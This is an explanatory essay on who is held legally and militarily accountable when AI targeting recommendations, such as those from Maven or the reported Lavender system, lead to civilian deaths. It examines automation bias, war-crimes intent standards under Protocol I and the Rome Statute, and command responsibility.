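# Who is held accountable when a decision recommended by AI ends in deaths

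## How a machine recommendation leads to a death, and the ways people are held to account

Armed forces have used computers to help identify threats and targets since the Cold War. In most of these systems, the software makes a recommendation, such as marking an approaching aircraft as hostile or listing a building as an enemy depot, and an officer decides whether to attack. Sometimes the recommendation is wrong, the officer approves the attack, and it kills airline passengers, allied aircrew or children in a school. An inquiry usually follows, and someone is occasionally punished. Who is held accountable depends partly on the law and partly on which of the many steps leading to the attack introduced the mistake.

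A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or classifies targets or threats for a person who then decides. The approver is the person whose consent releases the attack, whether an operator at a console or a general. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, write that such software can describe a situation, predict what will happen, and recommend an action. One program may do all three.

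The best-known current example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), it combines radar, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications in one display, then suggests which unit should strike a target and with what munition. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or over 340 a day. Accounts differ on how much of this targeting came from Claude, the language model that Anthropic supplied for Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. The difference may be mostly in wording, since a point of interest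 becomes a target when an analyst accepts it.

### From a sensor to a strike

A hypothetical target is a long shed with a walled yard on the edge of a port town. The enemy navy repaired patrol boats in the shed six years ago. A fishing cooperative has since moved in, and forty people gut and pack fish there on a working day.

A drone photographs the yard, and software trained on thousands of example pictures labels the shed a naval repair facility, with a confidence score of 0.91. Two groups of people shaped that label without knowing the shed existed. The developer, usually a company, chose the training pictures and the minimum score for a label to appear on the screen. The tester, often a government office, tried the model on other pictures and judged its error rate low enough for certain kinds of objects and terrain.

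The software's label is then compared with the armed forces' database of known installations, in which someone is responsible for each entry. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), the Defense Intelligence Agency manages the main American database, and only users with the right authority code can create, change or delete records in its controlled part. Other intelligence producers must submit a nomination or change request and wait for a review. This keeps out careless edits, but an analyst who spots fish crates in the yard may have no power to correct the entry, which still reads "naval repair" and so agrees with the software. The entry and the label look like independent confirmation, but they may not be if the developer took the training labels from the same database.

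Klare reports that Maven can then list targets by category, sort them by strategic importance, and produce new lists within minutes of receiving damage reports. Commanders set the priorities, and developers decide how the program applies them. If boat repair is a high priority that week, the shed moves up the list.

An intelligence analyst reviews the target folder, the electronic file that holds pictures, coordinates and legal notes. Under *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on targeting, a further check by the intelligence agencies, known as vetting, is optional. A commander asks for it when there seems to be a high risk of mischaracterisation, or of mixed civilian and military use. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity. They say the agencies' replies are meant to clarify risk and uncertainty, "not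 to reduce or share in the risk of a strike", so the risk stays with the commander. Commanders ask for vetting when something looks doubtful, but a target does not look doubtful when an old record agrees with its new label.

A board then checks the shed against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when its members may fire. A legal adviser advises the commander on the same points. Staff consult the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals and schools, and trained specialists estimate how many civilians the blast might reach. Most of these people work from the folder. If the shed is listed in the folder as navy, the lawyer has no obvious reason to object, and nobody has put the cooperative on the no-strike list. The commander or a delegate approves the strike. A missile crew at sea receives coordinates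 and a time, and fires.

The whole sequence can take months. For targets that turn up during the current day's operations, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know less before the attack than they would about a planned target. In air defence, the sequence can shrink to minutes or seconds, and the approver at the console may also have to do much of the analyst's work.

### Why a person's approval makes blame harder

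Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and applies force without further human intervention. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, though these constraints have begun to loosen.

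According to Blanchard and Bruun, a false identification by an autonomous weapon leads directly to an attack unless something prevents it, whereas a false recommendation causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. The same equipment can work either way. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system does. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, uses three common terms: a person "in the loop" must authorise the attack, a person "on the loop" supervises and may have a short time to veto it, and "off the loop" means no person is involved.

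Blame can remain unclear even when a person makes the final decision. The law supports holding that person responsible because, as Blanchard and Bruun note, people cannot transfer legal responsibility to a machine. But the commander who approved the strike on the shed relied on the folder for the beliefs behind that decision. The developer can truthfully reply that the software only made a recommendation, the tester passed the model for a purpose that someone else selected, and the keeper of the database never received a change request. With an autonomous weapon, nobody upstream could point to a last-minute human decision, and attention would probably turn sooner to the people who built and deployed it.

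Scholars call this the problem of many hands. Blanchard and Bruun think decision-support systems may make it worse because staff can use them early in planning, so an attack may rest on an output from several steps earlier that nobody can later trace. At the extreme, the approver accepts recommendations without scrutiny, and the system is in effect an autonomous weapon. Bode warns that a human in the loop can have no real influence on the decision. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how such a person may later take the blame for a system they had little control over.

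Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, but is less worried about responsibility. Militaries wrote rules on who answers when a ship runs aground, and Kahn expects, plausibly, that they will do the same for AI. But a rule that blames the captain seems fair largely because a captain can have somebody check the chart. Whether an approver facing hundreds of targets can check the folders will vary from one headquarters to the next.

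### Four kinds of error

The deaths in the shed could have come about in quite different ways, and each would lead an investigator to different people.

Suppose first that no navy ever used the place, and the model misclassified stacked fish crates as torpedo containers. An investigation would then examine the developer, the tester, and whoever used the model in conditions it was not built for. Such use is a common cause of failure in AI systems.

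In the story above, the fault is stale data. The software may have worked as designed on a record that was true six years earlier. Something similar happened before the American strike of February 28, 2026, on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 170 people by Klare's account. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, in a tool with no link to the official target database. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. Officials spoke of human error rather than new technology. Stale records can involve both, because a person fails to update a record and software then passes it on faster than anyone rechecks it.

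A misleading display is another kind of fault. The database might hold the right information, including the date of the last check, but the screen might show it two clicks below a red icon and a score of 0.91. The score expresses the model's confidence in a label, and may not even be a well-calibrated probability that the label is correct. An approver could easily misread it as the chance that the shed is a lawful target. The people who designed the screen and those who accepted it for service are responsible for this fault.

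Military doctrine, through orders or training, may also require staff to treat the system's label as correct unless they have evidence against it, or to work too fast to look for any. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that Israel's Gospel system, which recommends targets in Gaza, works in rapid cycles with as little delay or obstruction as possible between recommendation and attack, although a human formally authorises each strike. When a force works this way, an approver who trusts the machine is following instructions, and the error lies with people higher in the chain of command.

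Automation bias underlies all four. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. An analyst who sees the fish crates and explains them away as camouflage is making the first kind of error. An analyst who never looks at the gate, where the cooperative has painted its name, because no alert appeared is making the second, which is harder to notice from outside. Kahn stresses that the bias can persist despite contradictory evidence, and Bode that it grows under the stress and pressure typical of war. Experiments have measured it in several settings. But relying on a machine is often right. Kahn gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. A habit of trust that is sensible on average can look negligent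 after the one time it fails, and inquiries examine only that failure.

### What can happen to the people involved

Military sanctions run from a few days in a classroom to prison. The names below follow American usage, and other forces have rough equivalents.

| Measure | Who imposes it | What it means for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Unit commander | More instruction, sometimes with a bar on duty until the person passes a test |
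| Nonpunitive letter | A superior | Written criticism, which in the US Navy stays out of the official service record |
| Reprimand | A commander, often a general or admiral | Formal censure, which promotion boards may read later |
| Relief from command | A higher commander | Loss of the post |
| Non-judicial punishment | A commander, without a trial | Loss of pay or rank, extra duties or restriction, but no criminal conviction |
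| Court-martial | A military court | Possible conviction, prison and dismissal from the service |
| International trial | A court such as the International Criminal Court | Possible prison for war crimes |

The order is only approximate. Relief from command is legally an administrative step, yet it can end a captain's career, while a young sailor may recover from a fine within a year. The main dividing line is the court-martial. A superior can impose the measures listed before it because of a loss of confidence or a finding of carelessness, but from the court-martial on, prosecutors must prove a crime, usually including a guilty state of mind.

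Other forms of accountability do not target the approver. In a civil suit, victims or their families seek damages from a government or a manufacturer, and governments sometimes pay without admitting fault. State responsibility is a state's duty under international law to remedy breaches by its organs, whoever is personally at fault. Political accountability works through elections, resignations and questions in parliament. Air Force Times reported that after Minab, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon asking whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, and that 46 Senate Democrats had sent a similar request days before. Their party controlled neither chamber at the time, so they could not compel an answer.

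### Two kinds of inquiry

Somebody has to establish what happened before anyone imposes a sanction, and the US military does this through two separate kinds of investigation. A military superior orders a command investigation to find facts and recommend action, including discipline. A safety investigation is only for preventing future accidents.

The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) separates safety investigations from what it calls "legal investigations", which gather evidence for litigation, claims, discipline and public disclosure. The two run independently, and nobody who conducts the safety investigation may conduct the legal one into the same event. The instruction requires both in cases of friendly fire, where a force hits its own side or an ally.

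Safety investigators, unlike the others, can promise witnesses confidentiality. They must make the promise explicitly, record it, and give it only to witnesses who need it to speak frankly. The military may not then use the statement to support disciplinary action or to decide liability in a lawsuit. Investigators need this protection because an operator who fears a court-martial will not readily admit to having approved a target without opening the folder, and unless somebody learns that, the next operator will do the same. The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege* traces the protection to a 1963 federal court decision, *Machin v. Zuckert*, which the Supreme Court affirmed in another case in 1984.

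The protection covers a witness's statement to safety investigators but not the underlying facts, so a witness who tells a legal investigator the same thing is not protected in that second interview. If safety investigators find criminal conduct that caused the accident, they must stop and notify the authorities. In a criminal trial, a judge may order the release of limited portions of the protected material if a fair hearing requires it.

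According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force publishes its accident board's report, which may lead to discipline, but keeps its safety board's findings confidential. Unfortunately for outsiders studying blame, the published report is therefore the one for which witnesses had the most reason to be guarded.

### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about who gets blamed comes from very different kinds of records. Treaties, statutes and judgments show whom a court could convict and on what proof, but not whom prosecutors pursue. Inquiry reports give the investigators' reasoning in detail, except for what is withheld because of secrecy or the safety privilege. Three disasters have produced enough material for close study: the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, the Patriot missiles that hit allied aircraft in 2003, and Minab. Disciplinary files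 and court-martial records allow comparison across many more cases, but they omit everyone against whom no commander took action. Civil judgments show whether the bereaved can hold a government or a manufacturer liable at all.

Experiments can isolate the machine's effect by giving its advice to some volunteers and not others, but the stakes are far lower than in war. Researchers can also use incentive theory to predict how carefully a self-interested approver would check a recommendation, given who usually bears the consequences of a mistake. These predictions depend heavily on assumptions about how much time and effort checking takes and how likely it is to catch the error.

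## When the person who approves an attack can be guilty of a war crime

The law of war imposes duties on anyone who plans or approves an attack. Only some breaches of those duties are crimes, so an approver can break the rules and cause many deaths without committing one. Whether a breach is a crime usually depends on what the approver knew or believed at the time, and an AI system's recommendation can affect both.

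### What an attacker must do

The main duties are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), which lawyers call Additional Protocol I. The duty of distinction, in article 48, requires armed forces to always distinguish civilians from combatants and to attack only military objectives. Under article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The shed in the fishing port probably met that definition six years ago but no longer does.

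Under article 50 of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The rule for buildings, in article 52, is narrower because it presumes civilian use only for objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses, schools and places of worship. Lawyers could argue over whether a waterfront shed that a navy once used qualifies. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough, and neither helps the people inside a building if nobody at headquarters doubts that it is a military target.

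The proportionality rule in article 51 prohibits an attack on a real military target if it "may be expected" to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The test applies to the attacker's expectations, so a high death toll does not prove a breach. *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* describes compliance more broadly as depending on the attacker's judgement in the circumstances at the time of the decision.

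Article 57, on precautions in attack, matters most for decision-support systems. Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and anyone who learns that the target is civilian must call the attack off. The Protocol does not define "feasible", but a ship's captain with two minutes to identify an approaching aircraft can do far less than staff with weeks to check a planned target. The shed was on a target list for weeks and a drone was available, so the staff could plainly have checked the yard again. By not doing so, they probably breached article 57.

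### From a breach to a crime

Article 85 of the Protocol lists the breaches that count as war crimes. They include targeting civilians, and launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian losses. The attacker must act "wilfully", and someone must die or suffer serious injury. Failure to verify a target is not on the list. States must still suppress breaches like this under article 86, but can do so through discipline or better training.

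Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, makes the same distinction in the institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). A failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but a gross failure can be evidence that the attacker intended to hit civilians or knowingly accepted the risk.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) applies the *Rome Statute*, and Article 8 of that treaty makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. The Statute's proportionality crime is much narrower than the duty in the Protocol, because the attacker must know that the attack will cause the harm, and the harm must be "clearly" excessive in relation to the "overall" advantage. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, adds that under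 the court's Elements of Crimes, which set out what prosecutors must prove, the attacker must personally have judged the harm excessive. An approver whose screen showed no civilians will not have made that judgement.

Article 30, reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law*, generally requires the accused to act with intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and they know a circumstance if they are aware that it exists. The ICC's appeal judges took "will occur" to mean virtual certainty in their *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Thomas Lubanga Dyilo against his conviction* (2014), the case of a Congolese militia leader who used child soldiers. For attacks on civilians, the judges who tried another Congolese commander, Germain Katanga, required the accused to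 be aware that the victims were civilians, according to the Case Matrix Network's collection of rulings.

Article 32 covers mistake of fact, the defence that the accused believed something untrue which would have made the act lawful. It succeeds only if, because of the mistake, the accused lacked the state of mind the crime requires. The commander who believed the shed was used to repair patrol boats was not aware of attacking civilians, so the defence succeeds. Coco stresses that the mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable, although a judge may suspect that someone who pleads an absurd mistake is lying. The mistake must also make a legal difference. An approver who kills one fisherman after mistaking him for another has no defence, because both are civilians.

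Judges can infer knowledge from the circumstances. Case Matrix Network reports that the trial judges in one Sarajevo case considered whether a sniper might have mistaken his victims for soldiers. They noted that the victims were boys in civilian clothes, the weather was good, there was no military activity in the area that day, and the sniper was close enough to see whether his target carried a weapon. An approver in a distant headquarters sees none of this, so prosecutors would have to rely on the contents of the target folder and on any computer log of which pages the approver opened and for how long. If the log showed that the approver had enlarged a picture of people packing fish, the defence of honest mistake would be much harder to believe.

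Even so, an approver who simply trusted the machine would almost certainly escape conviction at the ICC. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) describes this as part of the "responsibility gap", where a person relies on an algorithm and there may be nobody with the state of mind the crime requires.

### Whether recklessness is enough

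Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of causing harm without aiming to cause it. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as a sufficient mental state in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003). Galić commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years, and prosecutors accused him of a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians. To interpret "wilfully" in article 85 of the Protocol, the judges adopted the Red Cross commentary, under which the word covers a person who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". It does not cover ordinary negligence, where the person never thinks about the result.

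The judgement is less clear than that summary suggests, because a later passage requires proof that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians. "Should have been aware" is normally the language of negligence, and the ICTY's own summary of the case omits those words. The judges added that where the victim's status was in doubt, prosecutors must show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant. Later ICTY judges kept the main rule, and in the *Prlić* case of 2013 they described it as settled that intent includes *dolus eventualis*, the civil-law counterpart of recklessness, and excludes negligence.

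*Galić* is still a weak precedent for convicting someone who trusted a computer. The judges found Galić guilty of spreading terror among civilians, a crime that requires the purpose of spreading terror, so they did not need recklessness to convict him. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021) tests the "recklessness assertion" against *Galić* and the later *Strugar* and *Perišić* cases.

An ICC pre-trial chamber ruled in 2007 that article 30 of the Rome Statute includes *dolus eventualis*, but the same chamber declined to rely on the idea a year later, according to Badar's *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* (2009). Coco writes that another chamber excluded it in 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. The 2014 appeal ruling on virtual certainty also suggests that article 30 excludes it, and Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*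 (2025) reads the *Katanga* case as confirming the exclusion.

The narrow reading is better on the present text. Article 8 uses "intentionally" where the Protocol uses "wilfully", and article 22 requires judges to construe crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Supporters of a wider reading can point out that article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", which might let the court adopt the ICTY's understanding of the crime.

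The table applies both readings to the approver of the strike on the shed.

| State of mind | What the approver thinks | ICTY reading of Protocol I | Prevailing ICC reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | "These are fish workers, and I want to hit them." | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knowledge | "This is a fish plant, but my orders are to clear the list." | Guilty | Guilty |
| Recklessness | "This could well be a fish plant. I could check, but I won't." | Guilty | Probably not guilty |
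| Negligence | "This is a naval shed." A careful approver would have noticed the crates. | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| Reasonable mistake | "This is a naval shed," after a proper check. | Not guilty | Not guilty |

### Which states have joined the treaties

According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. Both countries signed the Rome Statute in 2000 but later announced that they did not intend to ratify it, and neither has joined.

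This does not free them from the basic rules. The ICTY held that the ban on attacking civilians is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty. But it does limit who can hold a trial. Under article 12 of the Rome Statute, the ICC normally needs the consent of the state where the crime took place or the accused's state of nationality. Palestine joined in 2015, and the court has asserted jurisdiction over Gaza on that basis, which Israel disputes. The UN Security Council can also refer a situation to the court, but the United States can veto a referral. An American approver is therefore far more likely to face an American court-martial, on charges under US law that may require a different state of mind.

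The crimes of attacking civilians do not cover the allied aircrew whom a Patriot missile killed in 2003, because they were combatants. The question of a war crime would have arisen only if the missile had hit a civilian aircraft.

### A thousand proposed targets

Recklessness is harder to distinguish from an honest mistake when a machine proposes targets in bulk. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 people as enemy fighters and 90 per cent of its proposals are correct. About 100 of those people are then civilians. An approver who spends 20 seconds on each name gets through the list in about five and a half hours.

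Suppose also that this quick look catches ten of the 100 errors, and that the approver never rejects a real fighter. The force then attacks 90 civilians by mistake. A ten-minute review that caught 70 errors would leave 30 mistaken attacks. It would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. The slower review would therefore spare 60 more people and take less than three hours of staff time for each of them.

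For any one name on the list, the approver believes that the person is probably a fighter. A one-in-ten chance of error is far from virtual certainty that a civilian will be killed, so there is no intent under article 30. For the list as a whole, there seems to be intent, because the approver can be virtually certain of killing civilians without knowing which ones. If the errors are independent, a list of 50 names would be free of errors only about once in 200 times, and the chance that a list of 1,000 contains none is effectively zero.

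The overall error rate of a target list does not amount to intent to attack civilians, even if it makes some mistaken attacks virtually certain. A prosecutor might charge the whole list as a single campaign, as prosecutors did with the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo, and rely on that certainty to prove intent. But this argument would also make careful commanders guilty. A force that attacks 1,000 people with an error rate of only 1 per cent has about one chance in 23,000 of making no mistake, and some mistaken attacks are virtually certain in any long war, with or without computers.

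Knowing the error rate is much better evidence of recklessness, because an approver who knows it also knows that each approval carries a real risk of killing a civilian. The Red Cross commentary's phrase about accepting a possibility might already cover that, but it would also cover nearly every officer who is honest about uncertainty. The risk must also be unjustified, which depends partly on the time and effort needed to check. Saving three hours of staff time is a very poor reason to risk a civilian's life when the people on the list are asleep at home and pose no immediate threat. An approver who has 20 seconds because a missile is on its way has an excellent reason to act without further checks.

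Whether an approver is guilty over a particular target can depend on how detailed the available information is. The same 90 per cent average could come from 500 proposals with a precision of 98 per cent and 500 with a precision of 82 per cent. The first group would contain ten errors and the second 90. If the screen shows which group a name belongs to, an approver who spends 20 seconds on each name regardless of group is ignoring a specific warning. If it shows only a red icon, the approver may have no way of knowing which group the name belongs to.

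The approver often will not know the overall rate either. The tester measured it and the commander read the test report, but the person at the console may have heard only that the system works well. That approver is unaware of the risk and so is not reckless. The commander who set the 20-second pace is a more plausible defendant. Article 25 of the Rome Statute allows the court to convict a person who commits a crime through someone else, even if that other person is innocent, but prosecutors would still have to prove the commander's own intent. A separate doctrine can make superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes, but it is hard to apply when no subordinate committed a crime.

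A person can be negligent without being aware of the risk. Coco quotes the American Model Penal Code, under which a person is negligent if they should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and their failure to notice it was a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would do "in the actor's situation". A 10 per cent chance of killing a civilian is substantial by any ordinary standard. But if headquarters demands 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift, even a reasonable approver has less than half a minute for each, so the gross deviation would be in issuing the order that set the quota.

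### The reports about Lavender

These figures are invented, but they resemble what the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that a system called Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 of them. By their account, the army authorised wide use of the system after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found it was right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

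The Israeli army denied the central claim. In a statement that The Guardian published, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition.

The two sides may disagree less about the software than they appear to, since a program that cross-references intelligence and ranks the results could fit either description. They disagree more seriously about what the analysts did. An order to examine every target independently is weak evidence that officers did so if they had only 20 seconds for each one, and outsiders cannot check how long they took. If the officers' account is right, the people who read the results of the sample knew the error rate and authorised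 the quick review anyway. There would then be a serious case that they were reckless under the ICTY's standard, but they would still lack intent under the ICC's prevailing standard. If the army's account is right, a mistaken attack would be an ordinary intelligence failure.

The officers also said that, in the early weeks, the army allowed strikes on junior militants that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. The army replied that it assesses the expected advantage and civilian harm for each target individually. Mistake of fact would not help someone who approved such a strike, because they would have known about the civilians in advance. The argument would be about whether so many deaths were clearly excessive, and the machine's error rate would matter little.

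### Whether careless approval should be a crime

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, Bo (2021) proposes reading recklessness or *dolus eventualis* into the ICC's crime of attacking civilians, so that it covers people who knowingly accept the risk of killing them. In *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) replies to Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who favours the use of autonomous weapons, and disputes the idea that mistakes in war will always leave accountability gaps, whether or not AI is used.

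Bo acknowledges in the earlier article that even the lower standard would not produce a conviction in most settings where people work with machines, because working with a machine changes what the person notices and understands. Coco explains that recklessness requires awareness of the risk, which automation bias can remove. An approver who worries about the fish crates and signs anyway is reckless, but one who trusts the label too completely to look at the pictures is not. A standard of recklessness therefore gives approvers who have doubts a reason to check, but it also makes it legally safer to have no doubts.

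Courts could reduce that problem by applying the idea of wilful blindness, where a person realises that something is very probably true and avoids confirming it so they can deny knowing it. Coco reports that the legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed reading knowledge in article 30 this way, though no ICC ruling has done so. This reading would cover an approver who left the folder closed to avoid knowing what was in it, but not one who left it closed because they were tired or had seen the machine be right 200 times in a row.

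Other lawyers would keep honest mistakes outside criminal law altogether, as article 32 largely does. Their case is good. Soldiers decide quickly and with poor information, and a court that already knows the shed was full of fish packers will find the warning signs easier to see than they were. Criminal punishment carries a stigma that seems wrong for someone who sincerely tried to hit a naval depot. An approver who fears prison may also hesitate to act on a correct warning and let an attack through.

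But an honest mistake can still be a careless one. Many countries convict drivers who kill through gross carelessness, even if they sincerely believed the road was clear. The objection about hasty decisions is convincing for air defence, but much less so for a planned strike that waited weeks for approval. Unlike a complete exemption for honest mistakes, a standard of care that takes account of the time available can treat the two cases differently.

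The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin has therefore proposed a new offence of "recklessly perpetrating an international crime". Coco goes further and suggests that lawmakers consider negligence, or even strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. Negligence has a clear advantage in cases of automation bias, because trusting the machine too much is no defence if a reasonable person would have checked. A separate offence would also avoid stretching the meaning of "intentionally", and would not give a careless officer the same label as a commander who deliberately shells a market.

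Strict liability would punish an approver who did everything possible, which is a nearly decisive objection to it. A negligence offence is easier to defend, but prosecutors might use it mainly against the person at the console, whose name and 20-second review are on record. That would make the approver what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Legislators could reduce this danger by extending the offence to those who set the pace of review or put a system into service knowing its error rate. Coco also suggests requiring operators to explain in full why they accepted a machine's proposal. Such a record would help a court distinguish a considered mistake from a reflexive approval, but operators would not have time to write one if they spent only 20 seconds on each target.

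## What commanders and states answer for

If the commander who approved the strike on the fishing shed honestly believed it was a naval depot, a war crimes conviction is unlikely. A prosecutor might then try to prosecute the general above that commander, but this would be very difficult because the general can be guilty only if someone else committed a crime. The families of the dead might bring a claim against the state, which can be responsible even if nobody committed a crime.

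### From Yamashita to Bemba

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines near the end of the Second World War, when they killed tens of thousands of civilians. The American military commission that tried him in 1945 reasoned that a commander may be criminally liable when crimes are widespread and the commander makes no effective attempt to discover and control them. It did not find that Yamashita had ordered the killings. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand, and the Army hanged him in February 1946. Justice Frank Murphy, one of two dissenters, objected that American attacks had wrecked Yamashita's communications and that the victors were punishing him for losing control.

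Later treaties define this doctrine, known as command responsibility, more carefully. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent breaches, make sure their troops know the rules, and report or discipline offenders. Under article 86, superiors share responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that it was happening or about to happen, and did not do what was feasible to stop or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes this a rule in criminal trials at the ICC.

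The superior must first have had effective control over the offender, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crime or refer it to the authorities. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) lists the signs of control that the court's trial judges looked for in Jean-Pierre Bemba's case, including the power to issue orders, to discipline or remove fighters, and to send them into combat or pull them out. The general above the strike on the shed has that power over the commander and the missile crew. The keeper of the target database works for another agency and the developer works for a company, so the general would not be liable for anything they did.

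Someone under that control must also have committed a crime or been about to commit one. The superior must have known of it or, if a military commander, "should have known". A civilian superior, such as a minister, is liable only if they knew of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to it. Justice in Conflict argues that "should have known" is hard to apply to commanders who lack the expertise to foresee how an autonomous weapon will behave. That excuse is weaker for decision-support software, because a general doesn't need to know how a neural network works to notice that staff approved 1,000 targets in a shift and rejected none.

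Finally, the superior must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime, repress it or submit it to the authorities. Failing in any one of these duties can be enough. The crime must also result from the superior's failure to exercise proper control, but judges disagree about what that means. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020), some judges in Bemba's case required a high probability that proper control would have prevented the crimes, while others saw no need for a causal link.

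The same case shows how hard the test has become to meet. Bemba's militia murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The trial judges convicted Bemba in 2016, but the appeal judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two. Bemba had set up inquiries and put a few fighters on trial, and the majority thought that the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating troops in a foreign country. The majority held that a commander need not take every possible measure, and that judges must not rely on hindsight when they identify what the commander should have done. A general who had ordered a short course on automation bias and an occasional audit of approved targets could now mount a serious defence, even if neither measure had much effect.

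### An honest mistake protects the superior too

A prosecution of the general over the shed strike would probably never reach that argument. Spadaro describes command responsibility as derivative, because it arises only if a subordinate committed a crime "in all its elements", including the guilty state of mind. Yamashita's and Bemba's troops had plainly committed crimes, but the commander who mistook fish packers for naval mechanics had not, so there is no crime for which the general can be liable.

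Some defences available to a subordinate do not protect the superior. Spadaro cites the legal scholar Chantal Meloni's view that a superior can still be liable for failing to prevent a killing by a subordinate who has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. The killing is still unlawful, and the excuse means only that the subordinate does not deserve punishment. An honest mistake about the target is different because, without knowledge or intent, the subordinate committed no crime.

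The ICC's narrow reading of intent therefore protects both commanders and their superiors. Suppose the commander suspected the shed was a fish plant and signed anyway, and the general knew the staff did this regularly. Under the ICTY's recklessness standard, the general may be liable for not stopping it. On the prevailing ICC reading, the commander is probably not guilty, and so neither is the general. Training staff to trust the software therefore also reduces their superiors' risk of prosecution.

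The Protocol leaves more room for lesser penalties. Article 86 covers breaches by subordinates, including failure to verify a target, and the superior's responsibility may be "penal or disciplinary". A general who knew that analysts were skipping the check could therefore face discipline, but only if the general's own armed forces chose to impose it.

### Treating the machine as a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias propose treating the machine itself as the commander's subordinate. They focus on autonomous cyber weapons, which are programs that choose and attack computer targets without further instructions. They argue that such a program works within a system of orders, supervision and correction, much as a soldier does. Under their proposal, a commander who learned that the program had attacked a civilian network would have to fix the fault, send the program back to its programmers or withdraw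 it.

Spadaro replies that controlling a tool is different from controlling people. A superior cannot discipline a weapon or send it before a court. Effective control means the ability to carry out such duties, so a commander would never have it over a machine. Buchan and Tsagourias can answer that "repress" also means "restrain", and that a commander can restrain a program by withdrawing it. But the analogy between a machine and a subordinate helps little with decision-support systems, because the approver is already a human subordinate, and the difficulty is that this person did nothing criminal.

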